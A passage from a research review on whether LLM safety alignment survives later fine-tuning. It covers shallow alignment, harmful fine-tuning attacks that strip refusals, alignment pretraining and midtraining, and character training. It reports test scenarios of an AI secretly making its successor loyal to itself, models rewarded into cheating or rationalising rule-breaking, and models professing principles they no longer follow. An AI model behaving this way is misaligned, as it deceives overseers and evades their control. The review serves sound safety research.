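SAMSum is a set of chat conversations to summarise. More safety data left the model safer in ten of the twelve comparisons. The Llama-2-7B rows from Perin and colleagues fit the proposed explanation well, since extra safety data left the model safer after fine-tuning on either harmless set and less safe after identity shifting. With Mistral-7B, extra safety data left the model less safe after GSM8K and safer after identity shifting, but the identity-shifting results varied widely between runs. With 65,600 safety examples, three runs of the same attack gave success rates of 0%, 42% and 68%.

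The 100 harmful answers directly oppose refusal, yet the models with more safety data still finished safer at both sizes. So whether the later data is harmless or opposes refusal can't fully explain the conflict with rebound.

Ji and colleagues used up to 2,000 opposing examples from the same source as their safety data, while this test used 100 from a different source. Every model also trained on the same 52,000 conversations, which gave them similar practice at answering questions. Differences in practice may have caused the rebound.

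In the same results, comparing losses in percentage points can mislead. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful answers, the 7-billion-parameter model with 1,000 safety examples went from 22% harmful answers to 76%, a rise of 55 points before rounding. The one with the full safety set went from 3% to 64%, a rise of 61 points. Although this better-aligned model lost more points of safety, it still gave fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning and kept a larger share of its safe answers (37% versus 30%).

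A small amount of safety training may have almost no lasting effect. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful answers, models trained on 1,000 safety examples were about as harmful as models trained on none (76% versus 75% for the smaller size, and 84% versus 82% for the larger). The benefit appeared with 5,000 examples.

Both sizes of Llama-2 received the same safety data, so these experiments also test whether size helps. With the full safety set, the larger model kept a smaller share of its safe answers than the smaller one on all three tasks in the table. After SAMSum, for example, it kept 51% and the smaller model kept 73%. The larger model did slightly better on a fourth task, 100 harmless requests for lists. Two sizes from one family are weak evidence, and a fixed learning rate could have disadvantaged the larger model.

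### Safety data unlike the later task

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* is mainly about the content of the safety data. For each later task, the researchers ranked the safety examples by how similar a model's internal representation of them was to its representation of the task data. They then built two safety sets of equal size, one from the most similar examples and one from the least similar. Their hypothesis is that a model trained to be safe on a narrow range of inputs will lose that safety when later training covers the same range, while safety learned on different inputs should suffer less interference.

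The models with dissimilar safety data finished safer in 15 of 16 comparisons, though the effect was modest. The comparisons covered two model sizes, two safety-set sizes and four later tasks. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 safety examples and then on the 100 harmful answers.

| Average over eight comparisons | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
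| Advantage of dissimilar data before fine-tuning | 0.3 points | 5.8 points |
| Advantage after fine-tuning | 2.6 points | 6.9 points |

At 13 billion parameters, the models with dissimilar safety data were already safer before the later fine-tuning, so most of their final advantage didn't come from durability. At 7 billion, both groups started out equally safe, and the advantage after fine-tuning is small but more convincing. By comparison, increasing the randomly chosen safety examples from 1,000 to 5,000 lowered the final share of harmful answers by an average of 10 percentage points at 7 billion and 5 at 13 billion. This experiment therefore doesn't show that the content of safety data matters more than the amount.

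Similarity is also hard to use in practice. A company that sells fine-tuning could choose, from several safety-trained models, the one whose safety data is least similar to the customer's data, as the paper proposes. But a developer who releases a model's weights doesn't know what data others will use to fine-tune it. Training on a wide range of safety data is more practical, and Huang, Chen and Dong's experiments suggest that it slows the loss of safety.

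### Alignment in the first few tokens

The form of safety training may limit how much additional training can achieve. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that alignment mainly changes how a model begins its answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening is nearly enough to make a base model look safe too. When the researchers made the base Llama-2-7B begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%, because it had learned in pretraining how a refusal usually continues.

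When Qi and colleagues gave aligned models the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let them continue, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. They also compared the predictions of aligned and base models at each position in a harmful answer. The differences were large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, a pattern they call shallow alignment.

Shallow alignment helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss, the gradients and the changes in the model's predictions were all largest at the first few tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Harmless instruction data might have a similar but weaker effect, because almost every reply in it begins with a direct answer.

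More training of the same kind may do little to deepen alignment. Example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer, so supervised fine-tuning never shows the model how to recover from one. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one. Each further example also teaches the model less. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the gradient on that token's score has size $1-p$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Still, Perin and colleagues' models kept becoming more durable as the training data grew to 65,600 examples, even though every version already refused nearly all the test requests.

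*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow alignment to gradients concentrated on early tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a proof of this for both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). A base model tends to continue what it has begun, so the training signal is weak at later positions, and the fine-tuned model's predictions there stay close to the base model's. To counter this tendency, the paper suggests training the model to stop partway through harmful answers, at arbitrarily late positions.

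The order of the safety data can also change how deep alignment goes. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged order lowered the total probability of unsafe tokens about three times as much as standard DPO in all three models tested. Between token positions 20 and 100, where shallow alignment has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to assess a request before answering it. The change from training is then spread over the assessment and peaks near the token where the model commits to a decision. Overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision, so safety still depends heavily on one point in the output.

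Deeper alignment does not necessarily last longer under fine-tuning. The staged order made models more resistant to prefilled harmful openings, but that attack doesn't change the weights, so the result doesn't show whether safety survives fine-tuning. The most relevant evidence is Qi and colleagues' finding that safety lasted longer when they limited how much fine-tuning could change the first few tokens of a model's responses. This supports their account of where the damage happens, but the limit protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes it agrees to use it.

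### Predicting the damage before fine-tuning

If prior training affects durability, a model's internal state before fine-tuning should help predict its behavior afterward. Zhang and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which they fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's activations on the test questions alone and measured how strongly the activations pointed in each of 150 random directions. They then used a linear model to predict from those 150 numbers how harmless each answer would be after fine-tuning.

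The linear model's predictions accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting. Their typical error was 16 to 21 points out of 100, compared with about 24 to 26 points when predicting the average score for every question. Shuffling the scores removed the predictive power, so it wasn't due to chance.

Averaged over the six versions of the test, activations from the base model accounted for 39% of the variation, and those from the instruct model accounted for 41%. Whatever makes some questions more vulnerable than others therefore seems to exist largely before post-training. A simpler explanation is that the activations mostly encode each question's topic, and that any damaged model is more likely to give harmful answers on some topics.

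These predictions compare questions within one model, so they can't show which of two models will keep more of its alignment. Zhang and colleagues also point out that activations before fine-tuning can't determine the outcome alone, because the same instruct model becomes misaligned in different ways when fine-tuned on different data. To test the prior-alignment hypothesis this way, researchers would need to take many models with known amounts of safety training and predict each one's overall loss of alignment from its activations before fine-tuning.

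## Alignment data added during pretraining

The safety training considered so far came after pretraining, which uses far more text than post-training. Behaviour learned during pretraining might be harder to overwrite than behaviour added afterwards, but the opposite is also plausible, because a model's most recent training often affects it most. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about compassion after its main pretraining, raises the possibility that material learned last is more prominent in the model's memory, but also that mixing the same documents in throughout pretraining would have worked better.

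The effect of adding alignment data earlier is hard to separate from the effect of adding more of it. A model that receives alignment data from the start of pretraining usually receives more in total, and it may keep a trait longer for that reason alone.

### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compares four 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on different material about AI. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in midtraining. The baseline was trained on ordinary text, and a second model on text from which a keyword filter had removed most mentions of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

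The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Filtering lowered the rate less, to 31%, and documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%.

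Tice and colleagues measured these rates on 2,671 questions, and had written thousands of synthetic documents based on each one. They wrote none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, but the documents about good behaviour still cut the rate on those from 40% to 6%. The model had therefore learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. But the textbook questions have the same format as the others and similar themes, so the effect may not extend much further. Stories that simply featured a kind AI companion lowered the rate much less, and the documents about high-stakes situations barely changed the models' scores on a test of five broad personality traits.

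All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. Given a system prompt that called the model helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose it only 9% of the time.

That is good evidence that the effect survives ordinary post-training, but post-training did little to counteract it. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test was about deception and power seeking by the AI itself. Post-training did affect narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, and it removed most of the differences between the models in those traits.

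### Adding the documents throughout or only at the end

Tice and colleagues also added the documents about good behaviour at different stages. One model was trained on them only during midtraining, the last 9% of its training as a base model. Another was trained on them after midtraining, in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens, half of which were synthetic. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

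| When the model read the documents | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (baseline) | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Extra stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

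Tice and colleagues conclude that adding the documents only in midtraining captures most of the benefit, but their results support this only with the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt. Midtraining alone gave 20 of the 24 points gained by adding the documents throughout when that prompt was used, and 11 of 22 without a system prompt. The extra stage came closer to matching the full treatment, with a tenth of the synthetic text or less. Half of the text in that stage was synthetic, compared with 1% in midtraining, so concentration may matter as well as timing.

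Documents added late had a stronger immediate effect, but more of it faded after post-training. A model's advantage here is the gap between its misalignment rate and the baseline's. Without a system prompt, the model trained on the documents throughout kept 61% of its advantage after post-training, the model with the extra stage kept 45%, and the model trained on them only in midtraining kept 28%. The order is the same with the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt, but the differences are smaller.

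This somewhat supports the idea that behaviour learned early lasts longer, but the model with the most durable advantage was also trained on 11 times as many synthetic tokens as either of the others. Those two were trained on equal amounts, and the one that received them later kept more of its advantage. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

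### The model that read about misaligned AI

The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up better aligned than the baseline. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 21% of the time with the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt, compared with 34% for the baseline. Models trained on such documents only in midtraining or only in the extra stage did worse than the baseline, at 42% and 43%.

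Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. That might be right, but there is reason to suspect a quirk of this one run, because the model's misalignment rate had already dropped substantially in the first 2,000 updates of midtraining, although the share of documents about bad behaviour had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in the setup that would explain the drop. Without a second run, the result is weak grounds for deliberately training a model on stories about treacherous AI.

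### Further fine-tuning of the same models

Post-training is only one kind of later training, and developers design it to improve alignment. Tice and colleagues also ran two experiments closer to downstream fine-tuning.

In the first experiment, they trained the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, a large amount for harmless fine-tuning. The models generally stayed as aligned as they were after post-training. This was true whatever data they were pretrained on, so the fine-tuning was too mild to reveal whether alignment data in pretraining makes a trait more durable. The models had also already been trained on the multiple-choice questions during midtraining.

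The second experiment trained the four models on the harmful medical, financial and sports advice that other researchers had used to produce emergent misalignment. All four became broadly misaligned on all three datasets, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently did better than the others, even though the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI had started out much better aligned. After training on risky financial advice, that model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

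### Whether elasticity predicted these results

Tice and colleagues cite elasticity as one reason to put alignment data into pretraining. If fine-tuning pulls a model back towards what it learned in pretraining, developers should make sure that what it learned was good. The effect's survival through post-training fits this reasoning, but three other results don't.

Elasticity predicts that the baseline model should have drifted back towards its pretraining misalignment rate during the harmless fine-tuning. Post-training had lowered the misalignment rate by about 10 points, enough for a return to be visible, but Tice and colleagues saw none. This is only moderate evidence against elasticity, because the original rebound experiments used directly opposed data.

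Post-training lowered the misalignment rate without a system prompt by 24 points in a model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining. The same post-training lowered the baseline's rate by less than half as much. Elasticity also includes resistance to alignment, so the first model should have been harder to align than the baseline.

The third problem is timing. The compression theory behind elasticity accounts for how much data of each kind a model is trained on, but not the order. It therefore predicts that 5.5 billion tokens of alignment documents would have a much larger effect than half a billion. But before post-training, the half billion tokens used last had the larger effect, and after post-training their effect was close to that of the rest. These experiments don't support the theory's explanation, though its practical advice may still be sound.

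### Refusals after fine-tuning on mathematics

There is better evidence that safety data in pretraining helps models keep refusing harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that they had scored from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. They had another model rewrite moderately harmful pages as educational text that explains the risks. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, then turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

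All the models received the same kind of instruction tuning, which included refusals of harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on GSM8K math problems and measured the attack success rate.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 for harmfulness | 43.8% |
| Harmless pages and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
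| The same, plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues describe the attack success rate before the mathematics training as near zero for all models. But they also say that it nearly quadrupled for the model pretrained on unmodified text, which implies that it started at about 10%. Either way, the models' rates were much closer before the mathematics training than after it. A better starting level therefore can't explain much of the difference, and the modified pretraining seems to have slowed the loss of refusals.

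Removing harmful pages without replacing them made models slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues argue that safety training only suppresses what a model learned in pretraining, which then resurfaces. By that argument alone, a model trained only on harmless pages should have been the safest, because it had the fewest harmful behaviors to return to. They suggest that a model has to encounter harmful material to learn how to respond to it.

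They also inserted a special marker at random places in harmful passages during pretraining, covering 5% of the passages' length. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure called SafeBeam looks one token ahead in each candidate answer and discards the half most likely to produce the marker next. The paper's headline result, a fall in attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%, appears to include this procedure. Someone who downloads and fine-tunes a model can choose not to use SafeBeam, so 20.0% is a better guide to the effect of the pretraining text alone.

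Maini and colleagues compared adding the markers during pretraining with adding them only during instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the first model and about 30% against the second. The difference may not come only from starting earlier, because the first model had also seen far more marked text. The second had been through standard pretraining, so it probably lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons as well.

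### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data to test how early the safety material should start. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding the safety material from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. The models trained only on harmless text until the safety material was added.

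With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest after pretraining and again after instruction tuning. The results after one pass over GSM8K are less clear. Sam and colleagues recommend starting between 20% and 60% in their summary, but they name 20% as the best in their results and give 0% or 20% in a graph caption. The model that started at 60% apparently lost some of its advantage during the mathematics training, which would mean that starting late makes refusals less durable. Starting early is therefore a reasonable choice, but the experiment doesn't establish the best time to start.

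With SafeBeam, adding alignment data from the start of pretraining worked best at every stage, including after fine-tuning on GSM8K. This makes sense because SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to recognise unsafe text, and the models that got the data earlier were trained on this for longer. A simple classifier could also separate harmful from harmless text more cleanly using those models' internal activations.

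Timing and amount change together here too. The model given the safety mixture from the start trained on it for all 600 billion tokens, while the others trained on it for 480 billion, 240 billion and none. Sam and colleagues reply that safety didn't increase steadily with the amount, so timing must matter too. This is reasonable, but starting partway through could also have worked best if too much synthetic text is harmful at any point in training. Giving every model the same number of safety tokens at different points would show whether timing matters on its own.

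All three models that received the safety material kept receiving it until pretraining ended. The experiment therefore shows the effect of starting earlier, but not whether the effect of early safety data would last if the developer stopped adding it.

### Midtraining on written principles

Developers can also midtrain a model on documents that describe the principles it should follow. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model keeps such principles when a small part of the later data contradicts them.

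Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year. They trained others on documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models to follow instructions and used LoRA to fine-tune them on 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. Finally, they tested the models on cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest.

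The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with about 110 billion total parameters. After 190 million tokens of midtraining on the charter, it followed the charter in 90% of test cases. After the same amount of midtraining on low prices, it chose the cheapest crew in 92%.

These preferences were fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the charter model's rate of favouring the charter fell from 90% to 13%. When they instead used 164 replacements that favoured the charter, the other model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

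This result is less surprising than the 2% share makes it sound, because the 164 contrary examples were the only ones in fine-tuning that showed which principle to follow. The other 8,028 fit both principles equally well, so they did not reinforce the one from midtraining. The data-poisoning experiments also suggest that the number of opposing examples matters more than their share. Still, 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining, which weakens the case that principles learned before post-training will withstand data that opposes them.

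The model that had largely stopped following the charter still explained and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Questions about its values alone would not have revealed the change, so tests of durability need to measure a model's decisions as well as its statements.

Midtraining helped more with principles that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a version midtrained on unrelated text. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. But fine-tuning can also weaken principles that its examples leave out. Baines and colleagues midtrained models on eight rules of an invented programming language and fine-tuned them on examples of four. At all three sizes tested, the models followed the other four rules less often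 as fine-tuning went on.

The method of later training also matters. In a version of Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has about 26 billion total parameters, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Results from other laboratories also conflict. Baines and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution, its written principles, could persist through reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that midtraining effects tended to disappear when they trained models to reason.

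The experiments use a shipping charter as a stand-in for honesty, which is a poor match, and most of these results come from a single run. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that they copied public methods and that AI companies may have better ones. A commercial assistant's post-training would normally include many examples that reinforce its principles, but the researchers deliberately left such examples out of the ambiguous data.

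### Model size in these experiments

Tice and colleagues and Maini, Sam and their colleagues each used only one model size. Holding size fixed makes their experiments cleaner tests of prior alignment, but they can't show whether size changes the result. Comparing the 6.9-billion-parameter models with the 1.7-billion ones wouldn't help, because their training data and tests were different. It is also unknown whether a much larger model would need more alignment documents for the same effect, or a fixed number would be enough, as it was for the simple backdoors described earlier.

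Baines and colleagues compared model sizes and found that midtraining had no effect on the choices of Gemma-3-4B at any amount they tried, up to 50 million tokens. It did affect the models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters, so a model may need to be fairly large before training on a description of a principle changes its behaviour. Once a model had adopted the principle, though, greater size did little to preserve it. At all three larger sizes, the 164 conflicting examples removed most or all of the advantage over models midtrained on unrelated text.

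The one clear exception was GLM-4.5-Air midtrained on low prices, which kept a significant part of its preference. It was the largest model, so this could be an early sign that size helps. However, the same model lost its preference for the charter, and a simple rule like choosing the cheapest crew may be easier to retain than a charter with several tie-breaks. The amount of midtraining also varied between sizes. The 12-billion-parameter model received at most 50 million tokens about either principle, while the two larger models received 190 million or more.

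## How deeply character training takes hold

AI companies publish few details of their character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first complete open recipe in *Open Character Training*. They tested how deeply the character had taken hold by prompting the model to drop it, rather than by training it further. Only a few later experiments have tested what survives when such models are trained again.

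### From a list of traits to a persona

The method starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The one for a humorous assistant includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Maiya and colleagues wrote 11 constitutions. Some describe a manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or mathematical, and others describe values, such as those of an assistant that loves all living beings or one that disguises harmful advice as help.

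The next step is distillation. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, answers a set of questions with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answers the same questions without the constitution, and DPO then trains it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The training data leaves out the constitution, so the student has to learn the character from the answers alone.

In the last step, the student writes 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts is meant to teach details of the character that the short constitution leaves out. Distillation uses about 6 million tokens, and this step uses about 8 million.

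Maiya and colleagues trained instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They repeatedly told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it in a reply, and a judge model guessed which trait it had chosen. They then ranked about 150 traits by how readily each model chose them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution, so the training overrode much of the difference between the models' original characters.

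### Telling the model to drop the character

In the main depth test, the models answered 500 questions with an added instruction to drop the character. The eight instructions used included "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier trained on ordinary in-character replies then predicted which of the 11 personas each reply came from.

Maiya and colleagues compared four ways of producing a persona: a system prompt containing the constitution, activation steering (adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations), distillation alone, and the full method. System prompts were especially brittle, and models using them often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering was robust in Llama and Gemma but fragile in Qwen. The full method did better than distillation alone and had the highest average of the four. This broadly matches the RLHF Book's *An Introduction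 to Character Training*, which lists prompting, steering and training in order of increasing effect.

In a second test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the character-trained model wrote the next reply. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which combines how many personas it finds with how often it is right. A perfect score is 1.

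| Model | Distillation alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |

With the full method, the smallest model scored as high as the largest. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the largest model has only twice as many parameters and each model comes from a different family.

The full method uses more than twice as much training text as distillation alone, so its advantage could come from the extra training rather than from self-reflection. A fairer comparison would continue distillation for another 8 million tokens.

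The classifier has to choose one of the 11 personas, because "ordinary assistant" is not an option, so a faint trace of style could be enough for a correct guess. One of the eight instructions is to respond only in the way that feels most like itself, so a model with a new character should stay in character. Another is to respond in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, which an obedient model should do. A high average score may therefore partly mean that the model has become worse at following instructions about style.

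### Why resisting prompts differs from resisting training

A prompt changes what the model reads and leaves its weights alone, while fine-tuning changes the weights. A trait can be hard to dislodge in one way and easy in the other. Suppose the probability of an in-character reply is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b-cu)}},$$

where $u$ is 1 if the user asks the model to drop the character and 0 otherwise. The number $b$ is the strength of the character, and $c$ is how much the request weakens it.

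Suppose two hypothetical models both have $b = 3$. Model A has $c = 0$, so it replies in character 95% of the time whatever the user asks. Model B has $c = 6$, so its rate falls from 95% to 5% when the user asks it to stop. Model A's character would score as far deeper on a prompt test.

If both models are then fine-tuned on ordinary questions with out-of-character answers, $c$ has no effect, because $u$ is 0 in all this data. Each training step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers $b$ by $\eta p$ in both models, so they lose the character at the same rate. A model with a much larger $b$ and a larger $c$ would keep its character for longer under training but drop it on request.

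The scores from *Open Character Training* don't measure durability, although the two kinds of resistance may well tend to occur together in real models.

### Rewarding a character-trained model for breaking its rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran the most direct test in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They used synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b on constitutions with five rules. Three rules concerned avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. The other two, a preference for certain cheeses and a pro-American stance, were included because the original model lacked them, which made them easy to track.

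They then used more reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, up from 8%, while the character-trained models did so for 60%. By 120 steps, the original and character-trained models had about the same rate. When the training also kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts, the character-trained models' rate still reached 65%.

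Character training therefore delayed the loss but did not prevent it. The delay may not mean that the rule against harm was durable, because a model trained without that rule showed about the same delay. It may also have occurred because the character-trained models gave fewer harmful answers at the start, and reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does sometimes.

Khursheed and colleagues tried putting the constitution back into the models' instructions and, separately, starting their reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither brought harmful answers close to their original level. The reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply in 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. One such argument was that a shiv is "just a small weapon". As with the shipping charter in the midtraining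 experiments, a model's statements about its principles can persist after its behaviour changes.

The trained character survived better in behaviour that the new training did not reward. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat on these tasks, but on short writing tasks with exploitable scoring rules, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

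The artificial preference for certain cheeses mostly survived later training, while the artificial pro-American preference often eroded, even when that training did not reward breaking any rule. Two traits taught to the same model by the same method can evidently differ in how well they last. These results come from one model, with a single character-training run per constitution.

### Resistance to harmful medical training

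Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested both prompts and further training in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

A prompt telling the trait-trained model to act as a bad medical adviser lowered its average score on five health and mental-health tests from 0.455 to about 0.336. A comparison model, given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Both models responded about equally to a prompt asking for careful medical advice, so the trait training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

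They then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model lost much less on the three broad tests at the bottom. But this evidence on resisting training is less well controlled than the evidence on resisting prompts, because the comparison model here had received no reinforcement learning, while the one in the prompt test had. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

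The online post *Context Awareness* also tested the personas from *Open Character Training* under harmful fine-tuning. All 11 versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer critically misaligned answers afterwards than the baseline model. Most versions of Llama-3.1-8B did too, but the sarcastic persona behaved differently. A commenter on the post noted that earlier work had linked a model's internal sarcasm-related features to emergent misalignment, especially when the bad advice was obvious.

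One of the 11 personas is the assistant that disguises harmful advice as help. If even that persona protected Qwen, good values can't be the whole reason. The gpt-oss-20b experiment also points this way, since leaving out the rule against harm made little difference to the delay. The extra training may have made the models harder to change in general, or a persona's strong style may have made its answers look less misaligned to the judge. To isolate the effect of character, researchers would need a control model trained on an equal amount of ordinary conversation.

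Some kinds of training may also take hold more deeply than others, even with the same number of examples. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained some models to speak as the mathematician Ada Lovelace and others on data that causes emergent misalignment. It then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activations, to check whether the models represented what they said as true. After training on 7,049 examples, a Llama model's probe score rose by 0.17 with the Lovelace data and by 0.44 with the harmful data. The misaligned models also defended their claims more often when challenged. Imitating a historical figure is a narrow kind of character training, but the result suggests that a small harmful dataset could outweigh a character dataset of the same size.

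No one seems to have published an experiment that gives copies of one model different amounts of character training and then fine-tunes each copy on the same harmless data. This is a large gap in the evidence, because that comparison is the most relevant one to an ordinary company adapting an assistant.

### How steadily a fine-tuned model holds a persona

Harmless fine-tuning can at least make a model less consistent when it plays a persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models play 100 personas and answer 30 questions about morality ten times as each one. Its robustness score is one divided by the typical spread of the repeated answers.

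The score fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code, meaning the spread was about four times as wide. It fell by 60% after training on secure code, meaning the spread was about two and a half times as wide. Most of the measured instability therefore appeared without any harmful content, as with the medical data described earlier. Knowledge scores did not detectably fall after the insecure training, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely cause.

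The percentages understate the difference between secure-code and insecure-code training. When answers varied after secure-code training, they usually differed by one point on the 0-to-5 scale. Larger differences were more common after insecure-code training. In GPT-4o, repeated answers differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and question after insecure-code training, compared with two after secure-code training and none before fine-tuning.

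This experiment shows that fine-tuning on ordinary code can impair a model's ability to stay in character. Its personas came from prompts, so it doesn't measure how durable a trained character is. A trained character might weaken in the same way, or it might be steadier because it doesn't depend on a prompt.

### Which layers learn the new behaviour

How far bad behaviour spreads also depends on which layers of the network the fine-tuning changes. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five instruct models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine. They then measured the same behaviour in others, such as DIY. The two rates roughly followed

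$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly the behaviour spreads.

For a given pair of domains, models of different families and sizes fell close to the same line. Changing the learning rate, LoRA rank or length of training mostly moved a model along that line. So when the unsafe behaviour spread less, the model had usually learned less of it. The line is not universal, so when Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's unsafe answers from those of the other four, the predictions typically explained only about two-thirds of the variation.

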